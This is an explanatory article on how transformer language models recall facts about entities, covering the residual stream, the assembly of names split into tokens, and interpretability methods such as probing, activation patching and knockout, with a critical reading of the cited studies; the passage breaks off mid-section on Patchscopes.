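# How transformers build representations of entities and their attributes, layer by layer

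## A factual prompt inside a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network used in most current language models. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. To produce a longer answer, it runs repeatedly, each time with one more piece appended. Given the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", a trained model can rank "Apple" as the most likely continuation. The fact is stored somewhere in the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusted until the model could predict text like this. Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a network do, including how they lead from the prompt to the answer.

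The example and much of the vocabulary used here come from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). "Beats Music" is the subject, "is owned by" is the relation and "Apple" is the attribute. Geva and colleagues deliberately kept the task narrow. Each prompt has one subject and one relation, and the answer is the next token. They used only prompts that the model already completes correctly, so their account covers successful recall. They also accept the first part of a word as the attribute, such as "Wash" for "Washington".

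### Tokens, layers and a running sum

A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries for GPT-2 and GPT-J, the two models that Geva and colleagues studied). It splits the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, for example, into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Each token then receives a starting vector, a list of *d* numbers, from a lookup table with one row per vocabulary entry. "Men" therefore starts with the same vector in "Mennea" as in the title *Little Men*, except that older models such as GPT-2 also add a term for the token's position at this point.

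After that comes a series of additions. Every position in the text has its own vector, and layer $\ell$ updates the vector at position $i$ like this:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell-1}$ is the layer's input vector, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of its attention, $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small two-step network), and $x_i^{\ell}$ is the layer's output vector. All four are lists of *d* numbers, and $x_i^0$ is the starting vector. After the last layer, $L$, an output matrix turns the vector at the end of the prompt into one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

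The plus signs matter more than anything else here. A layer never replaces the vector; it adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the *residual stream* and treat it as a communication channel between layers, since it does no processing of its own. Written out for the whole network,

$$x_i^{L} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}\right)$$

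and because the output matrix is linear, the final score of "Apple" splits into a contribution from the starting vector plus one from every attention and MLP output along the way. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, get the split by simply moving the output matrix inside the sum. Whatever an early layer writes stays in the stream until some later layer writes its negative.

Attention is the only part that moves anything between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. For position $i$, a head computes a weight for every position $j$ up to and including $i$ by comparing the two vectors, and the weights add up to 1. It then passes each $x_j$ through a fixed matrix, multiplies by the weight and adds the result at position $i$. With $A$ for the weights and $W_{VO}$ for the fixed matrix of head $h$,

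$$a_i^{\ell} = \sum_{h}\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{\ell,h}\; x_j^{\ell-1}\, W_{VO}^{\ell,h}$$

The attention weights determine where the head reads from, and the matrix determines what it copies. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include this division in their definition of a head in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods.

At each position, the MLP takes only that position's vector, with the attention output already added, and computes $m_i^{\ell} = W_F\,\sigma\!\left(W_I(a_i^{\ell} + x_i^{\ell-1})\right)$. Each row of $W_I$ is a pattern that the vector is compared with, $\sigma$ suppresses weak matches, and each column of $W_F$ is a fixed vector that is added to the residual stream when its pattern matches. This structure seems suited to storing facts, since one pattern could match "Beats Music" and the vector it triggers could point toward "Apple".

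The equations leave out a rescaling step (layer normalization) and some constant terms. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so its MLP takes only $x_i^{\ell-1}$ as input, though the sum keeps the same form. Layer numbering also differs between papers. Geva and colleagues count layers from 1, while Zhang and colleagues write the update as a step from $x^{l}$ to $x^{l+1}$, which makes the first layer number 0. "Layer 10" in one paper can therefore be "layer 9" in another.

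Some large models of 2026 no longer fit the layer equation exactly. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), replaces the single stream with several parallel ones:

$$X^{\ell} = B^{\ell} X^{\ell-1} + C^{\ell} F^{\ell}\!\left(A^{\ell} X^{\ell-1}\right)$$

Here $X^{\ell}$ holds all the streams. $A^{\ell}$ mixes them into one input for the layer $F^{\ell}$, $C^{\ell}$ distributes the layer's output back over them, and $B^{\ell}$ blends the streams at every layer, so an early contribution no longer stays unchanged in the sum. In Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, layers retrieve earlier representations selectively instead of adding them all equally, according to Kimi (2026). Raschka writes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that DeepSeek made the residual path wider, whereas Moonshot connected it across layers with learned weights. Researchers developed the account of factual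 recall on models with the plain sum, and for these newer designs they first have to decide what counts as "the vector at a position".

### The prompt, position by position

Suppose that the tokenizer makes one token of each word (a simplification, since the real cut depends on the model).

| Position | Token | Role | Text within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beats | | Beats |
| 2 | Music | last subject token | Beats Music |
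| 3 | is | | Beats Music is |
| 4 | owned | | Beats Music is owned |
| 5 | by | last position | Beats Music is owned by |

The *last subject token* is the final token of the subject's name, here "Music". For Pietro Mennea, it would be "nea". The *last position* is the position of the prompt's final token, here "by", and the model predicts the next token from the vector at that position.

The right-hand column follows from the condition $j \le i$ in the attention sum. The model trains by predicting each token from the ones before it, and access to later tokens would reveal the answer. A mask therefore sets the score for every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight exactly zero. Every layer applies the same mask, so even after the last layer, the vector for "Beats" at position 1 is identical whether the text continues with "Music", "Electronics" or "me at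 chess". The vector at the last subject token is the first that can depend on the whole name.

The vector at "Music" also cannot depend on "is owned by", because those words come later. It would be the same if the prompt continued with "was founded in". So whatever the model retrieves about the company at that position cannot depend on which fact the prompt will ask for. This restriction disappears in "The owner of Beats Music is", because the relation comes before the name. Later positions also have access to the name, so the model could look up the company at "is" or "by" instead, but the mask rules out any position before "Music".

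### The standard account

The usual hypothesis about how the model gets from prompt to answer has four parts. In *detokenization*, early layers combine the pieces of the name into one representation at the last subject token. In *enrichment*, MLPs, mostly in the early layers, add many facts about the subject to that vector at once, most of them irrelevant to the prompt. In *relation transfer*, attention brings the relation, "is owned by", to the last position. In *extraction*, attention heads in the upper layers select the attribute that fits the relation from the enriched vector at "Music" and copy it to the last position, where the output matrix turns it into a high score for "Apple".

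Geva and colleagues described enrichment, relation transfer and extraction. Detokenization comes from research on words split into several tokens. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), citing Kaplan and colleagues, reports that models assemble these words at their last token in early and middle layers.

A model could easily work differently. Geva and colleagues point out that it has to merge subject and relation somewhere, but the merger could happen at various layers and positions, and either attention or an MLP could deliver the attribute. For instance, a model might copy the bare name to "by", where a late MLP would look up the combination of name and relation. The vector at "Music" would then not be enriched. The account could also be only partly correct, because a model might assemble names as described but add most of its facts somewhere else.

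### Four tools

Vocabulary projection and linear probes read information from a vector without changing the forward pass, while activation patching and knockout change part of it and measure the effect on the output.

*Vocabulary projection*, which many papers call the "logit lens", multiplies the vector at a token such as "Music" after an intermediate layer by the output matrix to see which words score highest. It needs no training or labelled data, and it makes some sense because all the layers write into one sum. It can show that a vector already favours "Apple", but a blank result proves little because, as *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) notes, the method only detects information that lines up with the output matrix. Geva and colleagues call it an approximation that is less accurate in early layers.

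A *linear probe* is a small classifier trained on the model's vectors while the model itself stays fixed. To test whether the vector at the last subject token encodes a company's industry, a researcher could collect that vector for a thousand companies, label each with its industry, and fit a matrix $W_P$ so that $\mathrm{softmax}(W_P z)$ gives the right label for a vector $z$. The researcher would then measure the probe's accuracy on companies that were not in its training set. A probe can pick up properties that vocabulary projection misses. Because the probe itself learns, a careful experimenter also trains one on random labels to see how accurate it can be when the labels are unrelated to the vectors. High accuracy on the real labels shows that a linear rule can recover the property, but not that the model uses it. Even when accuracy is low, the property may be present in a nonlinear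 form.

*Activation patching* copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its internal vectors. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the vector at one chosen layer and position with the saved one. They measure how far the scores shift from "Rome" toward "Paris", and repeat this for every layer and position of interest. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. These two share their language, grammar and the kind of fact that completes them, so a shift has to come from whatever processes the landmark. To trace the relation, researchers would keep the Colosseum in both prompts and make its city the answer to one and its country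 the answer to the other.

The direction of patching also matters. If copying a vector from an intact run into a corrupted one brings back the right answer, the vector was sufficient to restore it. If copying a vector from the corrupted run into the intact one breaks the answer, the vector it replaced was necessary. The two tests can disagree. When the output needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone does nothing, while corrupting A alone ruins the answer. When either component is enough, restoring A brings the answer back, and corrupting it does no harm. Causal tracing is a restoring experiment that corrupts the subject by adding random noise to its tokens. Patching can show that the difference between two prompts passes through a given vector, but it can't detect components that treat both prompts alike.

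Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, point out that a patched vector may be one that the model never produces by itself. In their simplest case, all the natural vectors of some class fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the second coordinate of its topmost point gives a vector $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. Such a vector may activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use, and the output can still appear to confirm the hypothesis being tested. Swapping whole vectors avoids mixing coordinates in this way, but the new vector still interacts with activations from a different prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends control patches with unrelated states, and tests on prompts that weren't used to find the effect.

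*Knockout* removes a component's output or a connection between positions. To remove an output, the researcher sets the output of an attention or MLP part to zero at a chosen position. To remove a connection, the researcher uses the model's own masking method. For example, setting the attention score from "by" to "Music" to minus infinity stops "by" from reading from "Music" at that layer. Information may already have crossed in an earlier layer, so Geva and colleagues block a run of neighbouring layers at a time, though information can still travel indirectly through "is" or "owned". Knockout can show that an answer depends on a component or a connection, but not what that component contributes. An unchanged answer does not prove that the component was unused, because a backup may have compensated for its removal. Zeroing an output also removes everything the component carried, including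 the information that the text is in English, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching between two prompts.

### Readable, used, stored

A sentence such as "the model keeps the owner of Beats Music in layer 20" combines three claims that need different evidence. "Apple" is *readable* in the vector at "Music" after a middle layer if a projection or a probe can recover it. The model *uses* it if later layers take it from this vector, so that changing the vector would change the answer. The layer's weights *store* the fact if they turn a vector without "Apple" into one with it.

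*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) says researchers should argue explicitly for certain inferences, including the one from "this information can be read from the model" to "the model uses it". The paper also divides use into causal relevance (whether a component matters) and causal role (what it does). A head whose removal ruins the prediction "Apple" might copy the attribute, carry the relation, or only signal that a company name should come next. A poor probe result doesn't rule out use either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a paper on image models, argues that a vector can affect the output even when a probe recovers little from it.

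*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives the distinction a mathematical form. Let $V$ be the true answer, $H$ the model's vector at the point of readout and $Y$ the model's choice. The available information is the mutual information $I(V;H)$, roughly how much an ideal reader could learn about the answer from the vector. The used information is $I(V;Y)$, and the ratio

$$\eta = \frac{I(V;Y)}{I(V;H)}$$

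lies between 0 and 1. A model with a low $\eta$ has the answer in its final vector and fails to give it. The upper bound holds because, at the readout, everything that reaches $Y$ has to pass through $H$. Halfway up the network, at "Music", that is no longer true. The answer may reach "by" along a route that bypasses the vector, and then $I(V;Y)$ can be large while the vector at "Music" contributes nothing. A claim about use at a particular place therefore needs an intervention at that place.

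Claims about storage concern the model's weights, which stay the same until someone retrains or edits the model, whereas a vector lasts for one run on one prompt. Saying that the model as a whole stores a fact is fairly innocuous. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that "store" is more than a metaphor because the weights encode information about the training text and determine the probabilities of the output. It is harder to establish that a particular layer stores the fact. Geva and colleagues carefully distinguish where critical information travels, which attention knockout tests, from where it is located. Patching may show that the vector at "Music" carries "Apple" onward, but every layer below has added to that vector, and the patch does not reveal which of them added the relevant part. If knocking out the MLP in layer 5 makes "Apple" disappear, layer 5 may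 hold the fact, or it may only have finished putting the name together so that layer 8 could look up the fact.

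## Assembling names from word pieces

A tokenizer splits words according to how often character sequences occur, without regard to meaning. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which relates to north or east. Tokenizers split many names in the same way, because most names are rare. A model that looks up facts by name would first need to merge the name's pieces at the last one, a step called detokenization, because a fragment such as "nea" doesn't identify anyone.

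Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, trace the term "detokenization" to Elhage and colleagues, who in 2022 found early-layer neurons that respond to "Libertarian", which their model received as "Libert" and "arian". Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, then searched systematically for such neurons in seven open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They chose 21 compounds, such as "social security", that mean something different from their parts. They tested whether probes limited to a few neurons could distinguish each compound from word pairs that share only one of its words. A single neuron was often enough to do this almost perfectly. In a larger sample of text, however, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases, and one neuron in the smallest model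 fired for both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Summing the activations of three neurons from one layer worked much better and separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination in the sample. Gurnee and colleagues explain that only one phrase can end at a given position, so a layer can encode far more phrases than it has neurons by giving each phrase its own combination of neurons.

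Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed that language models process text in four stages, starting with detokenization. The later stages are feature engineering (building up information from context), prediction ensembling (many components jointly promoting candidate next words) and residual sharpening (removing what would blur the final prediction). When they deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, the models mostly kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy, but deleting the first layer wrecked the output. They also found that early layers direct a larger share of their attention to the previous five tokens than later layers do. Both results are consistent with detokenization, but neither is specific to it. Every later layer depends on the first, so deleting it would do damage whatever its function, and nearby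 tokens also matter for grammar. Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis, with fuzzy boundaries between them.

### Erased pieces and an inner lexicon

If the vector at "Wars" comes to represent *Star Wars*, the separate tokens may become harder to find in it. Feucht and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. For every layer, they trained linear probes to recover the current token and each of the three preceding tokens from the current token's vector. They applied these probes to CounterFact, a dataset of factual prompts, keeping only the prompts that the model completed correctly (5,063 for Llama-2-7b). In ordinary text, information about current and previous tokens fades gradually from layer to layer. At the last subject token, it drops sharply within the early layers. The same drop occurs at the last token of words split into several tokens. It does not occur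 for single-token subjects, where the probe still identifies the preceding token almost every time.

"Erasure" is a slightly misleading name. Later layers may cancel or swamp the trace of the token, but the information may also survive in a form that a linear probe misses.

Feucht and colleagues also built a detector from the effect. For a stretch of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$, they compute

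$$\psi = \frac{1}{1+2n}\left(\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\;\sum_{i\in\{-2,-1\}} \pm\,\delta(t,i)\right)$$

where $\delta(t,i)$ is the drop, between layers 1 and 9 (counted from 0), in the probability that the probe at position $t$ gives to the correct token $i$ places away. The sign is plus if that token lies inside the stretch and minus if it lies outside. A high score should mark a stretch that the model treats as a unit. On Wikipedia text, 44.9% of the stretches that this method recovered from Llama-2-7b were split words or names, but it found less than 2% of all the split words in the text. For Llama-3-8b, whose vocabulary is four times as large, only 5% of the recovered stretches were words or names. Erasure is therefore a clear effect on average and a poor way to list what a model knows.

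The fading appears to be widespread. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models for the dictionary form of each word and found that accuracy was high in early layers and declined with depth. But control probes trained on random labels did about as well, so the early accuracy mostly reflects surface cues and memorization by the probe.

A more convincing test is whether the model itself can use the vector. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, ran several such tests, mainly on Llama-2-7B (their layer numbers may differ by one from those of papers that start at 0). They first asked a simpler question, whether the model separates real words from lookalikes. They shuffled the pieces of 10,000 words into nonwords, keeping typical first and last pieces in those positions, and classified each vector by its four nearest neighbours. Accuracy reached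 89% at the last piece, in the best layer, but only 61% one piece earlier, so telling words from nonwords depends on the word being complete.

Next they split ordinary single-token words into two or more pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked which entry in the model's input table was most similar to the last piece's vector. At layer 15, the closest entry was the whole word in more than 80% of cases, and 93.2% of the words were the closest match in at least one layer. When typos caused the split, the whole word was the closest match in about 40% of cases at the best layer.

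Words that the tokenizer always splits have no entry in that table. For these, Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at the last piece and inserted it as a single input token into a prompt for repeating a word. The model wrote out the original word, piece by piece, 64% of the time with vectors from layers 5 to 7, although it had never received such a vector as input in training. This worked from at least one layer for 77.4% of the words.

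Kaplan and colleagues call the set of words that a model recognises this way its *inner lexicon*, and they locate much of it in the MLPs. Attention from the last piece to the earlier ones is high in the first two or three layers and then drops by up to 90%. After that, the whole word tends to appear in an MLP's output a few layers before it appears in the residual stream. To test whether these MLP outputs matter, the researchers removed the ones that resembled the whole word for words such as "eating", split into "eat" and "ing". This affected about 5% of layers. Recovery of the word fell from 85% to 18%, while removing an equal number of random MLP outputs made little difference.

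They repeated this with the capitals of countries whose names they had split artificially. The model got 88% right with nothing removed, 74% after random removals and 41% after the removal of MLP outputs that resembled the country's name. An MLP output that resembles "France" may also contain "Paris", so removing it could delete the fact along with the name. The drop therefore doesn't establish that recall fails when assembly fails.

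### "po|or" against "err|or"

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out which components in these early layers do what. Their main model is Llama 2-7B, and they count its 32 layers from 0. The model has a single token for "poor" and another for "error". Busigin and Pinter feed it both words in two pieces instead, "po|or" and "err|or", and measure how close each one comes to the intact word. They call the measure *canonicity*:

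$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\left(x^{30}_{\text{split}},\; x^{30}_{\text{whole}}\right)$$

This is the cosine similarity between the vector at the last piece and the vector at the word's single token, both taken after layer 30, the second-to-last layer. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. "po|or" scores 0.91 and "err|or" only 0.48.

Canonicity also predicts the model's behaviour. The model's top next-token prediction matches its prediction after the intact word for 78% of splits in the highest fifth of canonicity, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. The failures are often easy to understand. After "ad|vanced", the model predicts words such as "technology", but after "advance|d" it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of a new word ("draft", "diet").

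Now compare the two runs. Both words end in "or", so the vector at the last piece starts out identical, and an MLP that had only this vector to work with would compute the same thing in both. Any later difference must come from the first piece, and only attention can bring it over. Busigin and Pinter therefore run "err|or", overwrite the attention output at "or" in layer 1 with the one saved from "po|or", and let the rest of the run proceed normally. They then measure how far the result has moved toward "poor":

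$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

where $c$ is the similarity to the intact word from the successful run. They did this for 6,409 pairs that share an ending. On average, the patch raises the similarity from 0.44 to 0.69, while the successful run reaches 0.91, so it closes 53% of the gap. No other single component has as large an effect in these pairs, and an attention output from an unrelated word closes only 8%. Layer 0 also has attention and could already have read "po", but patching it does nothing.

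To isolate the MLP, Busigin and Pinter reverse the design with 6,254 pairs that share a beginning, such as "fo|lder" (canonicity 0.94) and "fo|od" (0.51). The first piece is now the same in both runs, and attention's output at the last piece is nearly the same. Patching attention's output in layer 1 closes 1% of the gap, while patching the MLP's output in that layer closes 53%. They conclude that attention delivers information about the first piece and the MLP combines it with the last one.

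The evidence for attention's role is stronger than the evidence for the MLP's. When both words end in "or", the patched attention output can differ from the original only because of the first piece. But an MLP output patched from "fo|lder" into "fo|od" comes from the position of "lder", so it may carry information about "lder" alone. Busigin and Pinter's control uses MLP outputs from unrelated words, which close 12% of the gap, but these words don't share the ending. An output from another word ending in "lder", such as "ho|lder", would be a better control.

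What attention delivers is surprisingly slight. Three heads account for most of the effect and close 39% of the gap when patched together. The vectors that they write have an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the input vector of the intact word, against −0.01 for the other heads. Attention thus gives the vector at "or" a small push in the right direction, and the push depends on the first piece. It also matters far less in ordinary text. For pairs like "the cat" and "a cat", the same patch closes 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. (That measure compares the patched vector with the source run's own vector at layer 30, because "the cat" has no single-token form.)

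In longer words, the middle pieces help carry information from the first piece to the last. For example, "ant|ic|ipa|tion" and "part|ic|ipa|tion" differ only in the first piece, three positions before the last. In two-piece words, the vector at the last piece contains enough information to close 80% of the gap after layer 2. Three-piece words reach this level after layer 5, and six-piece words only one layer later. To find out why, Busigin and Pinter took a successful run and replaced the vectors at the middle pieces with those from the failed run. The middle pieces are the same tokens in both runs, so any harm to the final result must come from losing information about the first piece that they would have passed on. Each middle piece acts as a relay for two or three layers, starting about one layer later with each further position. Replacing all of them at once lowers canonicity by up to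 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. In four- and five-piece words, the combined effect is 1.4 to 1.6 times the sum of the individual effects, so the other relays seem to compensate when only one is disrupted.

### Does smooth scaling rule out lookup?

Busigin and Pinter also tested how the MLP does its part by multiplying the output of the layer 1 MLP by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose steadily from 0.78 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.95 at the normal value of 1, then declined. Because the curve has no step or plateau, they say it rules out a discrete key-value lookup, in which the MLP recognises a pattern and returns a stored vector. They cite Kaplan and colleagues among those who propose such a lookup.

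The experiment can't show this. By the time anyone multiplies the output, the MLP has already selected it. Suppose that the MLP is a perfect lookup table and returns one stored vector $v$, which the layer adds to the current vector $x$. The similarity to the intact word's vector $c$ is then

$$\cos(x + \alpha v,\, c) = \frac{x \cdot c + \alpha\, v \cdot c}{\lVert x + \alpha v \rVert\,\lVert c \rVert}$$

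which changes smoothly with $\alpha$ however abruptly the table chose $v$. With $x = (1,0)$, $v = (0,1)$ and $c = (1,1)$, it rises from 0.71 at $\alpha = 0$ to 1 at $\alpha = 1$ and falls back to 0.86 at $\alpha = 4$. This is the same shape as Busigin and Pinter's curve, and it comes from a pure lookup. The real measurement takes place many layers later, so a smooth curve does reveal something about those later layers, namely that they don't wait for the MLP's output to reach some minimum size. Even that holds only for the average, since thresholds that differ from word to word would blur into a smooth curve.

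Testing the selection would require changing the MLP's input. One could blend the attention output of "err|or" into that of "po|or" in small steps and watch whether the MLP's neurons switch abruptly or gradually. A gradual response would still fit most versions of the lookup idea, because the MLP formula weights each stored vector by how well its pattern matches, and many vectors can contribute at once. Kaplan and colleagues describe a "soft" lexicon that combines several vectors and may hold a word in more than one layer.

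The scaling experiment does show that assembly doesn't happen only in layer 1. With that layer's MLP switched off, canonicity is still 0.78, well above the average of 0.65 in the worst fifth of ordinary splits. Switching off the MLP in layer 0 does about as much damage.

### Position encoding and depth

Busigin and Pinter found both steps in all twelve models they tested, but at very different depths, and the depth correlates with how a model encodes position. *Learned absolute* encoding, which GPT-2 uses, adds a different trained vector for each position. *Rotary* encoding rotates each vector that attention compares by an angle proportional to its position, so that the comparison depends on the distance between the two tokens. ALiBi subtracts from each attention score a penalty that grows with this distance. The table gives the first layer, counted from 0, after which the vector at the last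 piece closes at least 80% of the gap.

| Model | Layers | Position encoding | 2 pieces | 3 pieces | 4 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 28 | rotary | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2-7B | 32 | rotary | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | rotary | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | rotary | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | rotary | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | rotary | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | 30 | ALiBi | 5 | 10 | 17 |
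| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 24 | learned absolute | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| OPT 1.3B | 24 | learned absolute | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | learned absolute | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | learned absolute | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | 32 | learned absolute | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Busigin and Pinter summarise this as 1 to 5 layers for models with rotary encodings and 5 to 10 for those with learned absolute encodings. Size, number of layers, tokenizer and training data don't separate the two groups. GPT-J and GPT-Neo are perhaps the best comparison, since they share a tokenizer and a training corpus, but GPT-J is more than four times as large. The pattern is striking, but it rests on twelve existing models. Several are from the same model family, none is newer than 2024, and none is a Qwen model. To show that position encoding is the cause, someone would have to train the same model twice, changing only the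 encoding.

Busigin and Pinter suggest that a rotary model can look one position back directly, whereas a model with absolute positions first has to work out which token is the previous one. They describe this explanation as untested, and the analysis by Kamoda and colleagues makes it less straightforward. Kamoda and colleagues studied the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) without running it at all. In its first layer, the input at each position is a token vector $e$ plus a position vector $p$, divided by a scale factor $\sigma$. The score that determines how strongly position $i$ attends to position $j$ therefore splits into six terms:

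$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^{\top} + p_i W p_j^{\top} + p_i W e_j^{\top} + e_i W p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\,e_j^{\top} + b\,p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $W$ and $b$ come from the weights of one attention head. The term $e_i W e_j^{\top}$ measures how strongly one token attends to another, regardless of their positions. In head 7 (of 12, counted from 0), the strongest partner for "iens" among all 50,257 vocabulary entries is "sap", as in "sapiens", followed by "Al", as in "Aliens". The same head links "Jackson" to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", so it also works for names made of whole words. Averaged over the vocabulary, its scores rank token pairs that are common in real text above other pairs with an AUROC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

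The two terms that involve only positions, $p_i W p_j^{\top}$ and $b\,p_j^{\top}$, together make GPT-2 favour nearby tokens from the first layer, but GPT-2 Large and XL take until layer 7 to assemble a two-piece word. The preference may be too broad to single out the preceding token, or the larger GPT-2 models may differ from the smallest one. The weights also don't show how the model avoids merging tokens that don't belong together. A single-token word has a neighbour too, and Kamoda and colleagues did not find the mechanism that stops the model from merging the two.

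These depths matter for factual recall because Geva and colleagues studied it in GPT-2 and GPT-J. If names behave like artificially split words, GPT-J may have assembled a two-piece name after layer 1, while GPT-2 XL may still be assembling a four-piece name at layer 17. That layer is among the early ones whose MLPs supposedly add facts about the subject. Knocking out one of those MLPs could then cause a wrong answer because the model failed to assemble the name.

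### Predicting failed assembly

The early layers also contain a signal of whether assembly will succeed. Busigin and Pinter took the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, averaged the vectors at the last piece in each group, and used the difference as a direction:

$$\hat{d} = \frac{\mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}} \rVert}$$

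The further a new vector points along $\hat{d}$, the more likely the split is to succeed. In Llama 2-7B at layer 2, this score separates successful from failed splits with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. A direction fitted on isolated words still reaches 0.91 on different words in sentences. Across the twelve models, AUROC ranges from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. Leaving out the middle 60% makes the task easier than in practice, where a warning system would also have to handle the doubtful cases.

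### Names that are always split

Measuring canonicity requires an intact word for comparison, so Busigin and Pinter could test only words that also exist as a single token, which rules out "Mennea". They acknowledge that their method excludes rare words, technical terms and proper names, and that detokenization arguably matters most for these. This leaves a large gap in an account of how models recall facts about named things.

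Artificial splits may also be a bad substitute for natural ones. In Llama 2's training data, "poor" would normally have appeared as one token, whereas a name that the tokenizer always splits would have appeared in the same pieces each time. Zheng et al. (2025) report in *Broken Tokens?* that models understand text split in unusual ways but treat it as if it contained misspellings. The processing of "po|or" could therefore be partly typo correction, which there is no reason to expect with "Men|nea".

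In names like "Beats Music", each token is already a word. It isn't clear whether the model treats such names more like "po|or", where layer 1 attention matters a great deal, or more like "the cat", where it hardly matters. The measure Busigin and Pinter used for "the cat" could help answer this, since it doesn't require a single-token form. One could patch from "Peter Jackson" into "Michael Jackson" and compare the result with the vector from the "Peter Jackson" run. This would show how much of the first name's influence passes through layer 1, but not whether the model had assembled the name correctly.

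Token erasure does apply to names that are always split, because CounterFact's subjects are real people, places and works. It shows that something unusual happens early on at the last token of a familiar name, but the probes don't show what replaces the tokens. Feucht and colleagues also tested only known entities, leaving open what happens with a plausible but fictional town or a person who isn't famous.

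The inner lexicon experiments come closer to showing that the model merges a word's pieces into one representation. If Llama-2-7B can write out a word from a single vector, even though its tokenizer always splits that word, the vector must contain enough to identify it. A vector that stored the pieces in order would pass this test too, but linear probes on the same model become worse at recovering the pieces in roughly the layers where the repetition works best. Together, the two results favour a merged representation over a stored list, although they come from experiments on different words, and a list stored in a nonlinear code would also fit. The 22.6% of words that the model never repeats are harder to interpret, because it may have failed to assemble them or may have assembled them in a form that doesn't work as an input. Successful repetition also doesn't show that a vector contains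 an entity's attributes, since it could contain enough to spell "Mennea" but nothing about a sprinter.

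## How a model registers which entity is meant

Besides the spelling of "Mennea", the vector at the name's last token might represent one particular man, or a set of facts such as "Italian", "sprinter" and "Olympic champion". In the standard account, the model gets from names to facts almost directly, which leaves open whether it represents the man himself at some step in between.

Test cases can distinguish the three possibilities. A representation of a *word string* would be the same for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state, but different for "Paris" and "the City of Light". The reverse would be true of a representation of an *identity*. A *bundle of attributes* would behave much like an identity in both cases, but it would also be nearly the same for different people with similar attributes, such as two Italian sprinters.

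A model could recall facts about an entity without representing its identity separately from its names. Most things have one usual name, so the weights could link facts directly to the words of that name, and again to any other name common in the training text. But a fact that appeared with only one name would then be unavailable under the others.

### Decoding a vector into text

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, use the model itself to describe what one of its vectors refers to. They run it on a source prompt, such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", and save the vector at "Wales" after some layer. They then run it on a second prompt, which contains three names with a short description of each and ends in a placeholder, "x". At the same layer, they overwrite the vector at "x" with the saved one. The remaining layers run as usual, and the model continues the pattern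 by writing a name and a description. In general form, the operation is

$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f\!\left(h_i^{\ell}\right)$$

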